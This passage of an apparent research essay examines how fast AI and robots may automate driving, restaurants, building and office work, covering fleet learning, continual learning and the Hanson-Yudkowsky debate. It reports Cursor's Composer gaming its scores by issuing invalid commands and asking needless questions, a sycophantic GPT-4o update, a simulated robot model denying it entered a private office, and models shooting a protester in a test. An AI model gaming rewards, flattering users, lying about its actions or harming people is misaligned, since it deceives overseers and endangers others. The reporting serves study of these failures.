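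If experience cannot remove some errors, learning slows further. If a quarter of today's errors are of this kind, halving the total requires nine times as much experience instead of four times. Waymo's study found such a constant level of error in its results, though its limited data and simplified description of each scene may explain part of it.

### Whether use leads to faster improvement

Wang and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which more robots gather more experience, which improves the shared model and makes it worth using more robots. This is a good reason to expect machines to learn faster than a human workforce, because every taxi in a driverless fleet can run a model trained on the whole fleet's mistakes, whereas new human drivers each have to learn from their own.

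The first company with a working product also gathers data before its rivals. Tomasik gives the example of Google's search engine, which has so many users that its records include even rare searches and spelling mistakes.

In driving, however, rivals can get some of the benefit without driverless cars. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, ten miles of observations were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. Any company with enough cars with cameras could collect similar observations, though they might be less useful than Waymo's, which came from the same vehicles and sensors as the demonstrations.

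In the simple model with α at 0.5, improvement accelerates steadily only if halving errors at least quadruples use. That is plausible for a household robot that fails at almost half its tasks, since few people want one until it gets much better. It is less plausible for Waymo, because permits, maps and costs now limit its growth more than its crash rate does.

There is also little sign so far that improvement is accelerating. Tesla's driving software has improved slowly despite the company's large supply of recordings, and Waymo's cars in California needed remote assistance no less often after another quarter and tens of millions more miles. One quarter is a short time, and expansion into harder areas may have hidden some improvement.

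Tomasik is wary of simple growth equations because problems may become harder as a system improves. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who observes that factory workers' productivity gains typically slow over time.

### Privacy and repeated approval

The experience most useful to an AI system is often the most private. A system in a benefits office could learn a lot from claimants' letters, but *RADE* cites research showing that outsiders can sometimes recover text that a language model has memorised in training. It is also much harder to remove information about a claimant from a model's weights than to delete a note on request, so there is good reason to keep personal details in notes and train only on general patterns.

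Each update may also make old safety tests invalid. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification, since test reports, security reviews and official approvals all refer to one particular version. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file. But learning changes how the model behaves, so the old test results may no longer hold even if the file is unchanged.

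Frequent software updates make it almost impossible to prove directly that self-driving cars are safe. If Waymo released new software every month, each version would drive only about 17 million miles, far short of the 275 million needed to compare death rates. Regulators therefore have to assume that results from earlier versions still apply, or rely on simulation and data on less serious crashes.

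The EU's AI Act allows some learning after deployment. The maker of a high-risk system, such as one that evaluates benefit claims, can describe planned changes at the system's first assessment, and those changes will not require a new one. This works for routine updates, but nobody can describe in advance everything that a system might learn from the public.

### Learning the wrong lesson

A system that trains on feedback learns whatever gets a good score. Cursor's coding model, Composer, twice learned to avoid bad scores without writing better code. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which the model gave an invalid command, so Composer began to give invalid commands when it was likely to fail. Later it started asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues fixed both faults by changing the scoring.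 They argue that such tricks are easier to notice with real users than in a simulation, because users complain.

However, users don't always complain. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the new reward had weakened the signal that had limited flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with some users, although a few expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release.

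A benefits office could make a worse mistake, because many wrong decisions produce no feedback. Some people who received false debt notices from Robodebt paid them. Software that counted every paid debt as a correct decision would have learned to send more false notices.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks AI is held back in offices mainly because it doesn't learn on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". After spending perhaps a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast, he concluded that big companies are holding back because it is hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models, not because the companies are conservative (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He attributes this difficulty to the models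 not building up an understanding of what a particular employer wants.

He compares the usual remedy, longer written instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and expecting the next one to play well after reading notes on what went wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models could transform the economy even if they never learned on the job, because people would find more uses for them and reorganise work around what they can do. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, goes further and says the limitations exist only for people who are not fully using the technology.

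Miessler's claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tests, in which even AI specialists could not get AI to do office work to the standard they expect of employees. Mowshowitz's point is stronger, since processing a simple housing claim, for example, depends more on clear rules than on a clerk's long experience. Patel's argument is most convincing for work that depends on years of unwritten knowledge about an organisation and its people.

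*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* gives 2032 as the date by which AI will learn on the job much as people do. In a later essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expected AI companies to make partial progress in 2026 but thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He expects the ability to arrive gradually, so he does not expect the first company that makes progress to pull far ahead of the others.

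The computer scientists Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed are more optimistic about the technical problem. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". They argue that the world is too complex for any system to learn in advance, so AI will have to keep updating itself. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this. Bosch's results are encouraging, but predicting when a machine needs maintenance is much simpler than doing an office job.

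### How fast organisations can change

A machine may learn quickly while the organisation using it is slow to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

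Suppose a benefits office needs two months to train and test new claims software, then ten months to rewrite its forms, agree new duties with its staff and get legal approval. If faster learning cut the two months to two weeks, the process would still take ten and a half months. Further progress in training could save at most two more weeks, and any larger saving would have to come from changing the office's other procedures.

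New organisations can avoid some of this delay. A robotaxi company can design its depots around driverless cars from the start, whereas a tax office has to keep collecting taxes while it reorganises. AI could speed up the reorganisation by drafting new procedures, but people would still have to agree to them, and some changes in government require a new law.

### Where learning in use should matter most

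| Application | Machines that gather experience | When an error becomes visible | Most useful process at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Thousands of similar cars | Usually within seconds | Fleet learning |
| Restaurants | A few robots of each type | Within minutes | Staff learning to use the machines |
| House building | A few machines on changing sites | After hours or years | Crews learning to use the machines |
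| Administrative work | Many copies of the same models | After weeks or months, if at all | Notes and memory |

Learning during deployment should matter most for driving. Its remaining problems are largely rare events, which a large fleet encounters sooner than a small one. Sudden braking or a call for remote assistance often identifies these events automatically, and thousands of nearly identical cars can then use each lesson. Fleet learning could therefore extend driving's lead over restaurants and house building, though it will not remove obstacles such as icy roads or a governor's refusal to issue a permit.

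Offices have far more copies of the same software, but they may discover a wrong decision only when someone appeals it. Each office also has its own rules and habits, so notes on these will often help more than changes to a shared model.

Restaurant robots get quick feedback, since a camera or a customer can detect a burnt chip, but there are too few of them to learn much from it. The phone-packing experiment used nearly seven times as many robots as Miso had in restaurants at the end of 2025. If robots that handle food became common, restaurants might gain more from fleet learning than driving does, because there is so little recorded data on handling soft and slippery things.

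House building will probably benefit last from learning during deployment, because some faults take years to appear. A bricklaying robot can measure at once whether a wall is straight, but a badly joined pipe may not leak until after the robot that fitted it has become obsolete.

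## Whether one general system would reach many kinds of work at once

Driving software improves the more it drives, so fleet learning extends an early lead. A general-purpose model could shrink such a lead. If the training that improves its paperwork also improves its cooking and bricklaying, machines for all three jobs might become good enough within a year or two of each other.

AI applications will arrive in sequence only if the abilities behind them arrive at different times and each ability is useful before the next one exists. Driverless taxis fit both conditions, since they carry passengers although no robot can wire a house. If one system gained every ability at once, or if governments banned the early applications until the later ones were ready, the applications would arrive together.

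### Many small insights or one general ability

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, and "foom" means such a sudden rise. Much of the debate is about who would end up in control, but the order of automation depends on a narrower question they disagreed on, which is whether ability comes mainly from a few general advances or from many specific ones.

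Hanson's main example is the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a team could get far ahead of everyone else this way, Engelbart's was in an excellent position to do it. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concludes that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. By that reasoning, kitchen robots and bricklaying robots will probably arrive separately, because each needs thousands of insights about its own kind of work.

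Tomasik, who expects partial advances to upend society many times, draws on similar arguments. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technologies, points out that growing knowledge forces people to specialise, so a small group can't get far ahead in every field. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall adds that an AI trying to outdo everyone on its own would have to outpace the whole world economy, and would do better to specialise and sell its services. If the AI industry specialised as Hall suggests, it would produce something like the popular sequence, releasing one paid service after another.

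Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, that together could eventually cover nearly all work without any single agent that does everything. These services could arrive at different times, but one of them would be the development of new services, which Drexler expects to speed up progress in AI. If it does, the services for cooking, building and claims handling could follow each other so closely that their order hardly mattered.

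Yudkowsky's case for sudden change starts from the human brain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People can build both, although evolution did not prepare them specifically for either. In the same way, a sufficiently general AI could overtake specialised kitchen robots and claims software without anyone solving each job separately. Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse, failed to overtake its competitors as human brains did partly because of "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own progress. A better mouse makes a programmer only slightly faster, but an AI that is better at AI research could build a successor that is better still.

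Tomasik replies that even human intelligence evolved gradually, since no child was vastly cleverer than its parents. That is a fair point, but gradual growth in ability can have sudden effects. If waiting tables, roofing and assessing claims all required about the same level of general ability, a model that improved gradually could still become good enough for all three in the same year.

Yudkowsky later also argued that regulation could hold back the early applications until much stronger AI exists. AI might then cause little economic change until it caused an enormous one. New York's refusal of driverless taxis fits this prediction, but Phoenix has had a public driverless taxi service since 2020. Regulation would prevent AI from automating different kinds of work one after another only if nearly every government held back the early applications. More often it changes the order of adoption,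 because an insurer can install software for its paperwork without a permit, while a builder needs permission for every house.

### Language models and office work

Software for translating, correcting grammar and completing computer code used to come from separate projects. The language models behind today's chatbots learned to do all three, and to summarise case files and fill in forms, through one training process. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation better than Hanson's.

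However, the abilities did not all become useful at once. In METR's 2025 comparison, agents that operated a computer through its screen were about two years behind those that wrote software, though the same kind of model did both. Many of Hanson's small insights are also still needed. An office has to connect the model to its old programs, write down its rules and decide who checks the results. Little of that work carries over to a hospital or a building firm.

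### Project Fetch

If general training improves only work on a computer, office work could be automated long before driving, restaurant work and house building. How much general training improves robots is therefore a better test of whether one system would automate all four.

Project Fetch tested whether a language model could set up and program an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into a team with Claude and a team without. Both teams had to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt most of the same steps alone, though a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

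| Who did the work | Time for the four steps that both teams finished |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 also wrote only about a tenth as much code as the team that had Claude's help. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics, so the gain came from general training, which fits Yudkowsky's argument.

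But Claude still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The human teams' programs had failed at this too, although people steering by hand managed it after some practice. They watched where the ball went and adjusted the next nudge, and cooking and building require many small corrections of this kind.

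### General models that move robot arms

Most robot arms that use AI run a purpose-built model. Engineers train it on recordings of robots at work until it can turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A general model has had no such training for the particular robot. It receives the images and outputs target positions for the grippers, and ordinary software calculates how to bend each joint.

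Until recently, language models were bad at controlling robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of simulated bodies and a real robot dog in July. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' success rates ranged from zero to 5.5% on one set of tasks for a simulated arm.

In September, Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, more than any of the 40 purpose-built models on the test's public ranking. The earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time with the same controls. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best purpose-built model overall, and with whichever of the nine leading purpose-built models did best at each kind of task.

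| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 | Best purpose-built model for that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 24.3% |

Astra outperformed each purpose-built robot model, but using the best of those models for each kind of task would succeed about 24% of the time, slightly more often than Astra. That figure favors the purpose-built models because the best ones were chosen after the results were known. However, Astra had the advantage of written task descriptions, which the purpose-built models did not receive.

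Astra lined up blocks correctly in half its attempts, while no purpose-built model ever succeeded. But it built a tower only 2% of the time, compared with 79% for the best purpose-built model. It also nearly always failed to pour liquid into a cup and never inserted tubes into a rack. A general model of this kind might soon sort a restaurant's deliveries, but it might take longer to do the work of plumbers and electricians, who spend much of the day fitting parts together exactly.

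Combining a general model with a purpose-built one has worked better than using either alone on harder tasks. The robot company Galbot reports its tests in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On ten fairly simple tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them down, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, while three purpose-built models each succeeded in 17 or 18. On ten harder tasks using simulated hands with separate fingers, Astra scored 16.6 out of 100 for progress and a purpose-built model scored 44.2. When that model proposed the movements and Astra reviewed them, the score rose to 61.6, although Astra changed only 12% of the steps.

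This arrangement would keep some of the gaps between applications. The purpose-built model trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, and somebody would have to record similar demonstrations for roofing, plastering and every other trade. The general model could reduce the number needed, since it can correct many mistakes the demonstrations did not cover.

### From simulation to real robots

Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones because their arms sag and their cameras drift out of position. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real arms after 33 attempts because its commands were damaging the equipment. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded at 76% of the tasks in one simulated test but only 40% of the tasks tried on a real robot. On simulated tasks that required exact positions and angles,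 it succeeded 11% of the time.

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, compared nine general models on a real two-armed robot. Each model attempted six tasks, such as stacking bowls or capping a pen, 20 times per task. Each attempt allowed at most 40 actions and earned partial credit for each stage completed. The best model averaged 48.4%, and the best score had doubled about every 54 days since July.

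That pace can't last on this test, because one more doubling would bring the score to almost 100%. The scores mostly reflect partial progress, and full completion was fairly rare. Astra graded the recordings, so some of the scores may be wrong. Even so, such fast improvement in work that needs hands is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume robots will keep improving as slowly as earlier ones did.

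The results also help separate two parts of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Astra's jump over GPT-5.5 was sudden and came with better performance at many tasks at once, but no company kept the lead for long. Google's Gemini 4 Argon set the record in Leet and colleagues' test, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 0.13 points behind. Hanson had expected advances to spread between competitors, because rivals learn from each other and share standards. He could be right about this while Yudkowsky is right that one kind of system will take up many kinds of work.

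Speed and price are still serious obstacles. In its fastest setting, Astra finished a stage every 1.1 minutes at $4.51 each, or about $245 an hour for computing alone. A Google model cost about $5 an hour but took more than four minutes per stage. Argon took so long to choose its next move that an arm sometimes overheated while holding an awkward position. In one of Galbot's simulations, 30 seconds of walking required 250 replies from Astra, averaging 40 seconds each, so the walk took about two and three-quarter hours. The simulation paused for each reply, but in a real kitchen a pan of oil would keep heating.

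One solution is to let the general model write a program that controls the robot quickly. Leet and colleagues describe a study in which Astra could both write such programs and move the arms directly. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, though it still took tens of minutes. Another solution, which *VICTR* (2026) recommends, is to train a small, fast model to imitate the large one. The small model could run on the robot itself.

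### Safe answers and unsafe robots

A model that can do several jobs may not be safe in all of them. The Claude models in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' experiment behaved much worse when acting as simulated robots than when answering in writing. The small model brought a toddler a knife, and even Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often the models would fail in real use. But the results show that good written answers are weak evidence of good behaviour in a robot.

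Models also differ greatly from one another. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put models in control of a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools. In one scene, a protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a worker, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot him in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

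Regulators and insurers will have good reason to approve a general model one job at a time, because a clean record in one job is little evidence that the model is safe in another. A model that has handled insurance claims well, for example, may not be safe carrying hot oil past a customer or working on scaffolding. Even if the model could do all these jobs on the day of its release, separate testing would mean that it started them one after another.

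### AI that does AI and robotics research

AI could also shorten the gaps by doing the research that the later applications still need. Engelbart's tools only helped people with their research, but current models can do some research alone. Anthropic had Claude train models, without human help, to do better on tests of ten kinds of misbehaviour, and it found improvements for all ten. In the *VICTR* experiment, Astra wrote the program that sent its own commands to the robot's arms 30 times a second and stopped them when necessary. Automation of research is still far from complete. In OpenAI's work, agents without help finished fewer than half of the research tasks that take two to four hours.

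Faster research would shorten some waits more than others. The table uses invented figures and assumes that each machine needs a period of software research, then a period of making hardware, building factories and testing.

| Machine | Software research | Hardware, factories and testing | Total at the ordinary pace | Total if research goes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office agent | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years | 1.5 years |
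| Kitchen robot | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years | 4.6 years |
| House-building robots | 14 years | 6 years | 20 years | 7.4 years |

The time between the first machine and the last falls from 14 years to about six. The order stays the same in this example, but it could change. A kitchen robot that required only two years of research and eight years of factory building and testing would also take ten years at the ordinary pace. With faster research it would take 8.2 years, and the house-building robots would be ready before it.

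Hanson observed that tools improve each other fastest when the cycle between them is short. An AI system can change a program, run it and read the result within minutes, and a company can run thousands of copies of the system at once. To improve a robot's hand, engineers have to design new parts, wait for a factory to make them, and use the hand until something breaks. AI can help with the design and test many versions in simulation, but the simulation needs measurements from real hands to be accurate.

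Some tests can't go much faster however good the researchers are. Concrete takes about four weeks to approach its full strength, and a robot that works outdoors has to be tested through a winter. Once a design works, a company can copy the software, but factories still have to build each robot. Robots could eventually shorten this delay by building robot factories, but people, or robots that people had already built, would have to build the first ones.
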